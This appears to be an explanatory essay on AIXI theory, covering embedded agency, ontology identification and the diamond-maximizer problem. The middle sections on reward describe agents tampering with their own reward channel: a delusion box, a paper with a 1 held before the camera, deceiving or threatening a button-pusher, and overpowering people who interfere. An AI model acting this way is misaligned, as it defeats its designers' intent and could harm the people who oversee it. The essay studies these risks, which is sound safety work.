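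If every program has to be deterministic, A can't assign a probability of one half. The agent instead has many versions of A, each with a list of results attached, and every entry adds one bit. After 100 results, the surviving version has a list of 100 correct entries and is exactly as long as N. The calculation gives the same result because the atomic theory can keep matching the data only by storing them.

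A theory that is right less often takes longer to overtake its rival. Suppose N gives the actual result a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, and 0.1 otherwise. Its odds then rise by a factor of 1.8 after most results and fall to a fifth after the rest. N gains about 0.53 bits per result on average, so it needs nearly 190 results to catch up. Observations about which A and N agree don't change the odds between them, so everything that once supported the atomic theory over its older rivals supports N equally.

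AIXI doesn't have to work out which object in N corresponds to an atom in A, because it compares only what the two programs print. Its beliefs therefore handle the change of physics well. A problem arises only if something else, such as a goal, refers to the atoms inside A.

### The Cartesian boundary

AIXI's beliefs about its own place in the world are much poorer than its beliefs about the rest of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI likewise interacts with its environment only through percepts and actions. Researchers call this assumed separation the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate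 substances.

A program in AIXI's hypothesis class can simulate a laboratory containing a robot with a computer chip. But the program reads the agent's action from outside the simulation, and the robot follows this input even if the simulated chip calculates a different action. Therefore, no part of the simulated world makes the agent's choices in any hypothesis.

In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger describes the boundary in terms of bridge rules. He says AIXI has a single bridge rule, which equates its percepts with what a program prints, and that no evidence can change this rule. But each program can still contain its own rule for selecting percepts from a simulated world, so AIXI can learn which of two cameras is its own, or that somebody has put a red filter over the lens. It can't form the hypothesis that its reasoning happens in the chip next to the camera, because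 its programs describe the source of its percepts but not its reasoning.

AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so no program in its class can simulate a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects more generally that AIXI defines rationality only by assuming an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about, whereas a real agent is a small part of its world.

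Limiting the computation doesn't solve the problem. Soares describes a predictor that considers only programs of fewer than l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also perform more than t steps per turn. The predictor gives every such world a probability of zero, and therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. If t is 1,000 and there are about a million programs, for example, the predictor performs about a billion steps per turn, but no world it considers performs more than a thousand.

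Soares gives AIXI-tl as an example of such a predictor. The example is inexact because the programs in Hutter's AIXI-tl are policies rather than environments. But the same limit applies to them, since none has enough time to simulate a world in which AIXI-tl is running.

Bensinger's dialogue raises the objection that a small program can contain useful generalizations about something larger than itself, just as a person can think about a galaxy. An agent may not need an exact simulation of itself to act sensibly. But a predictor that rates programs by their exact output can't use a hypothesis whose consequences it can't calculate. Soares therefore thinks a solution will need a theory of logical uncertainty, which would assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. He wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed. Researchers at MIRI proposed one, logical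 induction, the following year.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show that the boundary can change which decision is right. An agent faces a box of prizes. It can take one prize with action P, or try to crack the box open with action X and take ten. X requires reversing a hash, which means finding an input that produces a given scrambled output, usually by trying a huge number of inputs. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot, so an agent that overheats gets nothing whichever action it chooses.

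Suppose two agents both perform X. One uses an efficient method and stays cool, and the other overheats its processor. The game should give the first a reward of 10 and the second 0. But an environment program reads only the agents' actions, which are the same here, so it has to give both the same reward. No program in AIXI's class describes the game correctly for every agent that might play it, and the Legg-Hutter measure can't score an agent on it either.

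After a few attempts, AIXI could learn that X usually leads to a reward of 0. It still couldn't plan to reach X by a cooler method, because its formula compares actions but not the computations that produce them.

Defenders of AIXI suspect that such cases are rare in practice. As a partial remedy, they suggest counting some of the agent's computations as actions. A small inner planner could then choose to run a search slowly, observe the temperature and learn from the result. This would probably solve the game as Soares describes it. But the inner planner also produces heat, and its computations remain outside the model. The remedy works if the planner uses little energy compared with the searches it controls.

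Soares uses the term "naturalized induction" for the general task of defining good learning for an agent that is part of the world it learns about. Solomonoff's problem included a class of environments, a way of scoring predictions and a prior, and each of these is hard to define for an agent inside the world.

- The environments should all contain the agent, but it is unclear when a Turing machine contains a given algorithm.
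- The score has to allow for agents that build new sensors or make their surroundings easier to predict.
- The prior should favour simple worlds, which requires a measure of simplicity for whole worlds and not just for streams of percepts.

### Damage the agent has never experienced

Bensinger argues that an agent like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. In his dialogue, a character called Rob speaks for him and for MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and debates Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

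Suppose the agent has never been seriously damaged. One program predicts that its percepts will continue after the anvil falls, and another predicts that they will stop forever. Both have printed the correct percepts so far, so the agent gives more weight to the shorter one. Rob argues that the second program will be longer, because it needs a rule for stopping that no earlier prediction used. The agent will therefore expect to keep perceiving something, however much it knows about anvils.

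Xia suggests adding a special symbol for death, or allowing programs to halt. Rob answers that this makes death possible without making it probable. Xia then points to the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, after which a good predictor might well expect 2 and then endless zeros. Rob concedes the example but replies that a real agent's percepts don't fall steadily like this before it jumps off a cliff. They have gone up and down many times, and every bad period so far has ended.

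People can learn about death without dying themselves. If they watch others die and believe their own bodies are similar, they can conclude that the same would happen to them. Rob argues that AIXI can predict what will happen to other brains but can't draw this conclusion about itself, because none of its hypotheses treats its own mind as the same kind of thing as those brains.

Xia also proposes training the agent with small punishments whenever it goes near a cliff. Rob has three objections.

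- The agent would learn to avoid what its programmers consider deadly, which may leave out unfamiliar dangers.
- Small punishments don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and it may seem worthwhile to jump and find out.
- The agent may notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, and expect them to stop when that person leaves.

Specialists in AIXI have answered Bensinger's case. They see no practical difference between the end of all percepts and a permanent black screen with the lowest possible reward, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that predict the black screen. A program that simulates the camera and the reward circuit could predict it without a special rule for death, since a crushed circuit sends no signal. The specialists also point out that any learner, including a human, may fail to foresee a danger it has no evidence of.

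Specialists give a similar answer about damage to the chip that runs AIXI. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault makes the robot move its right arm whenever AIXI chooses to move the left. To AIXI, this is an environment in which the action has a different effect. As long as the fault changes the actions in a computable way, some program in the class describes it. AIXI can therefore expect lower rewards from the fault without knowing that the fault is in its own chip.

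This reply refutes the claim that AIXI can't represent damage at all. Bensinger's point about evidence is harder to answer, because the agent still needs some reason to expect the fault before it happens. Engineers might provide one by disturbing the chip in small, reversible ways. Whether AIXI then learns the right lesson depends on how it treats past actions that it would not have chosen, which the usual definition leaves open.

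The simplest approach is to take the history as it stands, so that AIXI treats its past actions as if a less skilled friend had been playing the game and had just handed over the controller. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules, so AIXI learns nothing about the danger of disturbing the chip. In an alternative version, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each step and treats what its arm actually did as part of its observations. Any difference between the two shows that something in the world interfered. If the interference follows the laws of physics, a program that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to predict it, and may also predict that a falling anvil would interfere permanently.

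A proof shows that this modified agent copes with computable interference as well as AIXI would cope with an environment that visibly changes its actions. The proof assumes exact calculation, and the agent needs careful engineers to provide its early experience. The result still weakens Bensinger's conclusion considerably, because an agent can learn to protect its hardware without ever believing that the hardware does its thinking.

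AIXI can't benefit from a faster chip, because its definition already assumes unlimited computation. A real approximation of AIXI could benefit, but it would have to predict the choices of a more capable version of itself, which it can't yet simulate. The modified agent might treat its past mistakes as interference and learn that more computing power reduces them, but nobody has proved that it would.

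### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct approach removes the boundary between agent and environment from the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Each program must therefore print the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts what percepts would follow if that action came next in the sequence. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody had proved it.

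Their test environment returns the agent's last action as its next percept, so action 1 brings percept 1 and action 0 brings percept 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn it. For some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the correct next percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

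The failure is possible because actions now affect the weights. A program gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it is worse at predicting the percepts. In the ordinary version, the actions are inputs, and a program gains no weight for predicting them.

Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they sum to 1 removes the problem in this environment and in every other deterministic one that a program can describe. The missing probability must therefore have gone to programs that stop printing, since rescaling would not have removed a persistent expectation of the wrong percept. It is an open question whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance.

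The negative result is limited because it depends on a sequence of actions that no computer could generate, chosen specifically to mislead the predictor. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

Another weakness of joint AIXI is that the true source of its history includes its own choices, which no program in its class can compute. Its hypotheses therefore lack a grain of truth. Researchers at MIRI had already dealt with the corresponding problem for ordinary AIXI in 2015 by giving both the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version excellent and perhaps underrated. But it still assumes unlimited computation, so its implications for an agent that improves itself are unclear.

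Orseau and Ring (2012) had gone much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which defines a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a group of bits on the environment's tape. This completely removes the boundary between agent and environment, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. Soares objects that the definition requires a prior over environments and so leaves the problem of induction unsolved.

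### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the single sequence with a grain of truth. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's next action and its next percept. The agent applies Bayes' rule after each action and each percept, so it treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world.

The effect is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, separately, to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and considers two universes equally likely, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect.

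An ordinary AIXI-style agent updates only on percepts, so it gives its copy a one-half chance of cooperating, whichever action the agent itself takes. It expects a payoff of 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. The embedded agent considers what it would believe after each action. If it cooperated, it would rule out the universe in which both defect and would expect a payoff of 3. If it defected, it would expect only 1, so it cooperates.

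Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the reasoning by arguing that similar agents tend to behave similarly. It also proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes leads to such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

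The hypotheses have to include the agent's real universe. This raises the same circularity as AIQI's grain of truth, and a reflective oracle can again deal with it. The paper also introduces an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult, and proves that such a predictor exists. If the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the correct probabilities for both its actions and its percepts.

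This partly answers Bensinger. An agent of this kind can treat itself as one of several similar agents, so it could learn something about its own future from what happens to the others. One version plans a single step ahead and uses its model of itself to predict all its later actions. In principle, that agent could predict that it would act badly after an injury, whereas AIXI always assumes that its later choices will be the best available.

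The Heating Up game remains difficult because the agent still chooses between actions rather than between ways of calculating them. A full planner also ignores its model of itself when it looks for the best policy, and considers each action as though it were free to take it. Neither construction gives a practical algorithm. How best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve is still an open question, according to *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which launched an AIXI safety laboratory in July 2026.

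The agent's knowledge of the rest of the world has also changed less than the word "universe" suggests, because a universe in this theory is a rule that assigns probabilities to one agent's actions and percepts. Two simulated worlds that give every history the same probability still count as the same hypothesis, even if one has a diamond in the sealed vault and the other doesn't. The agent still receives its rewards with its percepts, so the contents of the vault don't affect what it tries to achieve.

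## Three places to put values in AIXI's formula

Values enter AIXI's formula in only one place, the square brackets that hold the total reward. A programmer who wants AIXI to value the diamond in a sealed vault has to replace the total reward with another expression. Researchers have proposed a utility function that takes the whole history of actions and percepts, and one that takes a program together with the agent's actions.

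To compare these with reward, suppose a programmer wants as much diamond as possible. The agent can grow diamond on a tray in view of a camera, or in a sealed vault that no sensor reaches. It can also hang a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera.

### Reward

Suppose a device estimates from the camera image how much diamond is on the tray and sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1. No discovery in physics can leave the goal of maximizing this reward undefined. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the set of possible percept sequences is a fixed part of the agent's ontology. When AIXI's best theory changes from atomic to nuclear physics, the rewards are still numbers between 0 and 1, so the agent never has to translate its goal.

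De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world and the reward is only a proxy for them. In a 2012 post about AIXI's goals, Anja Heinisch gives the example of an agent that is rewarded whenever Bob pushes a button. The agent can please Bob, but it can also threaten him, deceive him or find somebody else to push it.

Ring and Orseau formalized this problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent alter its percepts before receiving them. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes every percept on unchanged, but a reward maximizer can program it to replace every reward with 1.

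Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since no reward is greater than 1. The agent therefore starts to use the box no later than when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If growing diamond on the tray brings an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. At P = 0.75, for example, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honest work at most 0.70.

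The inequality favors honest work by assuming that, in a world without a box, work would earn the maximum reward and an attempt to use the box would earn nothing. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent can program the box and keep working in the same cycle, so the attempt may not reduce its reward from work. In that case, even a P of 0.01 is enough to make the attempt worthwhile, because it raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.604.

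Ring and Orseau call this an argument, not a proof, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that a delusion box exists. An agent with a dogmatic prior might never try one. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

An agent that sends itself perfect rewards can still be dangerous, because it can replace the reward while leaving the rest of the percept intact, so it can still see the world and plan. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version, the delusion box guarantees the maximum reward for as long as the code stays the same, so the best policy is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

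Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would likely discover such an opportunity by itself. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of their paper in The Conversation, describes a box that displays a number for how good the world is and a camera that reads the number to the agent as its reward. Past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the agent learns that its reward depends only on what the camera sees.

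From then on, the best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The agent can always make this slightly more certain with more energy and more defences, and people need some of the same resources and might take the paper away. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Their argument needs several assumptions, including that the agent loses little reward by running the test and that it can overpower those who try to stop it.

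A reader commenting on Heinisch's follow-up post, *Save the princess*, objects that a shortcut can be possible without being likely. The chess computer Deep Blue could act only on a chessboard, so no amount of computing power would have let it blackmail its programmers. The objection is sound for agents with such narrow actions, but a machine that can grow diamond can probably also take shortcuts such as covering a camera.

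Designers also have to prevent more than one kind of tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the function's input, and proposes separate design principles against each. In the tray example, the agent could reprogram the device that estimates the amount of diamond, or it could show the device a photograph.

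### Utility over histories

Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reward-based agents would secure their rewards whether or not they achieved what their designers wanted. His alternative was to give the agent a utility function over its whole history. Heinisch developed this idea for AIXI the following year. If u is the utility function and the percepts contain only observations, the formula becomes

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} u(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

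The capital U is still the universal machine. The agent considers the same possible futures with the same weights as before, but now calculates the value of each future itself.

Reward is a special case, because the observations can include a reward and u can add the rewards up. The new version is at least as flexible, but Heinisch notes that it is harder to specify. Someone has to decide the value of every possible history before the agent starts, whereas a person with a reward button can wait to see what the agent does. Dewey also described an agent that starts with several candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which is right. Its designers don't have to choose the function in advance, but they must specify what counts as evidence for it.

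Because u depends on the agent's actions as well as its percepts, it can give a low value to any history in which the agent hangs up the photograph. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, accepts that this is an improvement but points out that the prohibition would have to be perfect. If u penalizes photographs but not mirrors or painted glass, the agent has a reason to use those.

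A goal based on observations alone does no better than reward. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants to reach a goal once and values success half as much for each cycle of delay. Suppose the agent needs 13 cycles to produce the observations that count as success without the box, but only 3, the fewest possible, with it. If P is the probability the agent assigns to the box working, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and working without it is worth at most 2⁻¹³. The agent therefore uses the box if P is greater than 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

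One of Ring and Orseau's agents does avoid the box. It gives higher utility to less probable histories, so it seeks observations that rule out as many programs as possible. A box that runs the agent's own program gives it little new information, so this agent prefers to observe the world. Its utility function depends only on the history, but the goal is to gain information, so the agent has no preference for diamond over coal.

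A programmer could try to define diamond by using better instruments. The function u might require that a scale register the right weight, that a hard point fail to scratch the sample, and that an X-ray pattern match the one for diamond. Each test makes deception harder, but u still receives only readings, such as pixels and numbers on dials. If two worlds produce the same readings after the same actions, u has to give them the same value, even if the vault is full of diamond in one world and empty in the other, where a device imitates the readings.

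### When a best policy exists

Many utility functions over histories don't have a best policy if the agent lives forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that one exists if the function is continuous. Continuity here means that for any tolerance, however small, there is some cycle after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that tolerance. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, everything after the tenth cycle adds less than 0.001 in total.

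Their example of a function without a best policy uses a button that pays only once. The total reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses the button in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. Pressing in cycle 10 brings 0.9, and pressing in cycle 100 brings 0.99. Whenever the agent plans to press, waiting one more cycle would be better. The function isn't continuous, because even after the agent has waited a million cycles, the utility can still end up either 0 or almost 1.

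Mennen had already used nearly the same example in 2012. An agent that always takes the action with the highest achievable value would keep waiting and end up with nothing. Mennen suggests that the agent could instead choose a tiny number ε at the start, pick a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the limit, and follow it forever.

With a general utility function, the designers also have to decide whether the weight of programs that stop printing represents the agent's death or its ignorance. A standard sum of rewards makes this choice easy to miss, because a dead agent collects no more reward.

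Another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows that the decision can change what the agent does. Action 1 is safe and brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that no percept arrives in that cycle or any later one. The reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

| Policy | Value if silence means death | Value if silence means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst |
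|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If silence means death, the agent receives no reward after it, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, the agent has to fill in the missing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter use a Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst possible continuation. But the lowest reward in this example is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 per cycle, and the agent takes the dangerous action despite its pessimism about unknown rewards.

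The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0. If rewards can be negative, an agent that equates silence with death may prefer to die, because death ends the punishments. Assuming the worst has one technical advantage, since a computer can then approximate the resulting values from below for a wider class of utility functions. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism.

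Under a diamond goal, existing diamond should keep its value when the sensors stop sending data. If a designer treats that loss of data as the agent's death, the value of a history that ends early should depend on how much diamond will remain afterward. There will be no later percepts from which to measure that amount, so the designer needs another way to estimate it.

### Utility over programs

Mennen proposes to value what happens inside the programs. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything in the simulated world, including the contents of the vault. To use this information, Mennen starts from AIXI's original formula. For any one course of events, all the programs in the last sum print the same rewards, so the total reward can move inside that sum:

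$$\left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} = \sum_{q} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The two sides are equal, but the right-hand side has a separate value for each program. Mennen can now replace the total reward with a utility function that takes the program q as well as the actions:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

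The percepts still determine which programs remain, but they no longer determine how good the outcome is. Suppose the three actions in the diamond example have the following results.

| Action | Diamond the camera shows | Diamond that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Grow diamond on the tray | 6 kg | 6 kg |
| Hang up the photograph | 10 kg | 0 kg |
| Grow diamond in the vault | 0 kg | 8 kg |

A reward maximizer hangs up the photograph. An agent that counts the diamond in its camera images and has a flawless rule against faking those images uses the tray. Mennen's agent uses the vault, provided it is certain that the correct program simulates the diamond inside.

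The agent may not be certain what the vault contains. Suppose one program simulates 8 kg of diamond in the vault, and another, three bits shorter, leaves the vault empty because its contents never affect the camera. The shorter program has 8/9 of the weight, so the agent expects only 8/9 of a kilogram from the vault and uses the tray. No experiment can correct these weights. They did not matter when AIXI was only predicting, but here they affect its choices.

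Mennen writes that this agent is in no danger of deluding itself. *Save the princess* contains a short proof that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box for the sake of the delusion. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a certain action amounts to self-delusion and have given the action a utility of 0 there. The agent then takes the action only if it is useful in some other environment. The conclusion follows easily from this assumption, but identifying those environments and assigning the utilities is nearly all the work.

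Heinisch also proves that the two kinds of utility function can produce the same choices. To turn a function over programs into one over histories, take the average value of the programs that fit the history h, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Both sums run over the programs that print the percepts in h. In the vault example, ũ is the 8/9 of a kilogram that the agent expects. So a function of actions and percepts exists that makes the agent pursue diamond as well as Mennen's formula does. But to write it down, the programmer first needs u(q, a₁…aₘ), the amount of diamond each program contains. The conversion also makes the values harder to approximate. A computer can approximate the denominator only from below, so dividing by it gives an estimate that may be too high or too low at any stage. Heinisch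 tentatively prefers Mennen's version for this reason.

### Reading an arbitrary program

In Mennen's formula, u has to calculate everything that happens in a given program and how desirable it is. The first calculation is possible in principle if the agent has a finite lifetime, because a computer can run the program until it prints the last percept and record every symbol the machine writes on its tape. But the record consists of bits, and u still has to calculate how many kilograms of diamond they represent.

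Some goals are easy to state in these terms. In a comment on *Save the princess*, Mennen gives the example of an agent that cares whether the machine prints 0s on a part of the tape that the agent can't see. All the programs run on the same universal machine, so a rule that counts 0s in certain cells applies to all of them.

Diamond has no such common form. One program might store a list of atoms with their positions, and another might store the strength of a field at each point of a grid. A third might keep a compressed description of the vault and never unpack it, because no percept depends on the details. A rule that finds diamond in the first program would find nothing in the others, or might count unrelated numbers as carbon. Yudkowsky made this objection in an early comment, noting that AIXI's predictors "vary freely in ontology". He concluded that AIXI can't have a predefined utility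 function over the future of its environment without major changes to its design.

Mennen's approach also works less well if the hypotheses are probability distributions over percepts. Such distributions have no internal states and may not determine whether there is diamond in the vault, so Mennen accepts them only if, together with the observations, they determine everything that happens in the environment.

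Another comment on *Save the princess* raises the possibility that the real world is at least as complex as the agent, so that no program in the class simulates it correctly. AIXI may still predict its percepts as well as any computable predictor. But u would evaluate only approximations of the world, which Bayes' rule selects for how well they predict percepts, not for whether they contain the right amount of diamond. An approximation could predict the camera's images very well and still be badly wrong about the world that produces them. The objection applies to any real agent, since a real agent is smaller than its world. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) likewise bases utility on a learned model, but restricts the method to environments about which the designers already know something.

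### Why a raw count of diamonds fails

Even a perfect method for counting diamond in every program would not be enough, because the count has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves that under two assumptions an unbounded utility function gives every policy an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, with a positive lower bound that a computer can calculate. The second is that a program can find percepts with a utility above any given number.

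The proof works because utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose 40 extra bits turn an ordinary program into one that predicts 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms of diamond. They reduce its weight by a factor of about 10¹², so it still contributes about 10⁸⁸ kilograms to the average before any other reduction. A few more bits can specify a vastly larger number. The largest number that an n-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function of n, while the weight falls only as 2⁻ⁿ. Infinitely many programs therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, so their sum can't be finite.

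Evidence doesn't rule out these programs, because each can begin by printing exactly what the agent has already observed. Every action then has an infinite or undefined value, so "arg max" doesn't identify a best action.

De Blanc's utility functions take sequences of percepts, so his theorem does not literally cover a count of diamonds in the world. He calls this restriction perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends but not about the people themselves. But the same reasoning applies to Mennen's formula, because a short program can fill an unseen part of its simulated world with an enormous amount of diamond. Mennen notes that his sum might not converge if u is unbounded, and assumes it is bounded.

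A finite lifetime helps keep expected utility finite only if utility depends on histories. Heinisch points out that with a finite number of possible percepts, the agent has only finitely many histories to average over, so its expected utility is finite even if the utility function has no upper limit. But infinitely many programs can print the same short history and contain different amounts of diamond. Defining utility on programs instead of histories allows it to depend on what is in the vault, but the vault can then hold any finite amount of diamond. Heinisch suggests that a number system with infinite quantities might allow an agent to compare infinite utilities, but does not develop the idea for Mennen's formula.

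The usual remedy is to limit the utility. If D is the amount of diamond in tonnes, one choice is D/(D + 1), which rises with every extra gram but never reaches 1. One tonne has a utility of 0.5, nine tonnes have 0.9 and 999 tonnes have 0.999. A program of weight 2⁻⁴⁰ can now add at most 2⁻⁴⁰ to the total, however much diamond it predicts.

The agent still prefers more diamond to less when the outcomes are certain, but it becomes very cautious about risk. It would rather have 999 tonnes for certain than a 99.8 per cent chance of a billion tonnes, although the gamble offers about a million times as much diamond on average. Once it has 999 tonnes, making another thousand tonnes is worth about as much to it as reducing the chance of losing everything by 0.05 percentage points. The scale is also arbitrary. If the formula measured D in grams, the agent would become this cautious after making its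 first kilogram.

A bounded utility function can still lack a best policy. Suppose the agent starts with no carbon, gains one tonne per cycle, and has a single chance to turn all of it into diamond. Converting it in cycle t yields t − 1 tonnes, so the utility D/(D + 1) is 1 − 1/t, the same as for Wyeth and Hutter's button. The agent can always do better by waiting another cycle. Discounting solves this but changes the goal again. With a discount of 10 per cent per cycle, the agent converts its carbon in cycle 4 and gets three tonnes of diamond.

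## Why a goal stated in atoms fails when physics is not atomic

A cap on utility and a discount help only if the agent can work out how much diamond each outcome contains. A programmer who wants the agent to count carbon atoms has to write the counting rule before the agent starts to learn, when no one knows what physics it will come to believe. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about this difficulty, a sensible rule for counting atoms leads the agent to ignore the world its designers care about.

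### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky started the website Arbital to explain and discuss problems in AI safety. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the task of writing a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on an unrealistically large computer. The task deliberately avoids the limits of real computers and the complexity of human values, since diamond seems easy to define. If nobody can write even this program, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle to giving an AI system the right goal.

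The page defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. The definition covers slightly more than diamond. For example, it counts one carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature. This matters little, because nearly every atom in a diamond crystal counts, so an agent maximizing the total would choose the crystal.

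In the full version of the problem, the agent runs on a physical computer inside its world, so it has to protect the computer and deal with other agents that may predict its choices. A simplified version puts the agent behind a Cartesian boundary and leaves out the other agents. According to Arbital, the main difficulty left in this version is plausibly ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside a model whose form nobody knew in advance.

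Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two reasons why this is hard. First, we may not know the true basic physics, and so may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Second, even if we did, we might be unable to find diamond in the agent's model, because the model could represent it in any number of ways. Yudkowsky's technical tutorial on the discussion site LessWrong compares these to an unknown territory and an unknown map.

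The unknown map alone defeats the project for plain AIXI, because no general rule finds carbon in arbitrary programs. Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a program that simulates a large universe, finds a highly intelligent civilization in it, and gives that civilization a reason to predict AIXI's percepts. To count the diamond in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, and then find its concept of diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already calculated the amount. The utility function needs a value for this program because it belongs to the class, whether or not it would ever have much weight.

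### AIXI-atomic

Yudkowsky removes the problem of the unknown map by restricting the hypotheses. In this story, the programmers know the atomic physics of about 1900 but no nuclear or quantum physics. Each hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical, indivisible atoms, and all the simulations use the same format. Each atom is represented by a whole number for its type, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts every type 6 atom whose list contains exactly four atoms, all of type 6.

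If hydrogen is type 1 and carbon is type 6, the carbon atom in a methane molecule is written as 6 followed by 1, 1, 1, 1 and adds nothing to the count. A carbon atom inside a diamond is written as 6 followed by 6, 6, 6, 6 and adds 1.

This agent is called AIXI-atomic. In the LessWrong version, its hypotheses are universes of up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. None of them can contain more than 10¹⁰⁰ carbon atoms, so the expected number is always finite. De Blanc had listed using a smaller class of hypotheses as one way to avoid infinite expected utilities.

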